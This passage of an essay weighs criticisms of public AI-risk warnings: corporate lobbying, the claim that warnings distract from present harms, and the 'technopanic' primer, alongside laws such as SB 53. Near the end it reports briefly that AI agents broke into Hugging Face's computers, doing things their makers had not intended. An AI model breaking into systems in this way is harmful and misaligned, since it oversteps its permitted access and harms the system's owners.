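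Companies have sometimes asked for regulation in public and worked against it in private. In May 2023, Altman told the Senate that a government agency should license powerful models. A month later, *Time* reported that OpenAI had urged European officials to make their rules less burdensome for the company. A critic could reasonably conclude that companies are more willing to discuss distant rules than to obey rules that would soon apply to them.

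These facts are a reason to discount what a company says about its own product, but they are a poor explanation for the warnings as a whole. Yudkowsky and Bostrom gave such warnings long before anyone was selling chatbots, and Hinton left his job at Google to speak freely. A company that only wanted publicity could instead promise to cure cancer, which would impress investors without encouraging voters to ban its product.

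Another version of the objection is that large companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. SB 53 does not fit this well, because its strictest duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million and small competitors are mostly unaffected. A licensing system like the one Altman proposed would be a better example, but no legislature in the United States has adopted one.

### Distraction and technopanic

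Critics also argue that warnings about extinction distract from the harm AI does now. When the Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a pause in AI development, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that it should have focused on exploited workers, synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. That autumn more than 100 unions, charities and experts complained that Britain's summit on AI safety had left out the people most affected by AI.

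Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this distraction in individual readers, and the laws governments have passed only partly support the critics. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024. In May 2025 Trump signed a law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and that August Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI. Most of the European law covers present uses. The warnings may still have diverted money and researchers, which is harder to measure. The British summit is a fair example of who is invited to discuss AI when the subject is extinction.

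Some measures help with both kinds of problem. A law that protects employees who report a dangerous hacking tool can also protect those who report a biased product. SB 53 mainly protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Legislators could have made it more useful to the critics, with few drawbacks, by covering reports of other harms too.

The complaint about technopanic comes mostly from people who expect regulation to do more harm than AI. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues wrote their primer for the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favours rapid technological progress. They list signs of technopanic, including religious language, constant references to films such as *The Terminator*, demands for sweeping controls, and silence about the drawbacks of those controls. They argue that news outlets then compete to publish the most outlandish claims. They also accept that AI can pose real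 threats and that many of its critics are level-headed.

Their strongest example is Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in Time, in which he wanted governments to shut down all large training runs and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In the three and a half years since, the main laws on catastrophic risk have instead required testing, plans and reports. The case for keeping warnings among technologists would be much stronger if public warnings led governments to adopt policies like Yudkowsky's. Politicians seem to have taken the most extreme demands as a sign of how worried some people were, as most readers probably did.

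A defender of the primer could say that the laws are modest because people like its authors resisted them. This is partly true of SB 1047, and it may be true of others. But public debate includes a check on bad rules, because the people who fear them also hear the warning and can argue against them. They would have less reason to argue if only the builders had been warned.

Events since the primer appeared in May 2024 have also made it harder to dismiss the whole subject as a panic. Two years later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's computers. The attack showed that AI systems could do serious things their makers had not intended, as technologists had been telling each other in private for many years. It did not show that AI will cause human extinction, and a skeptic can fairly point out that people contained the attack.
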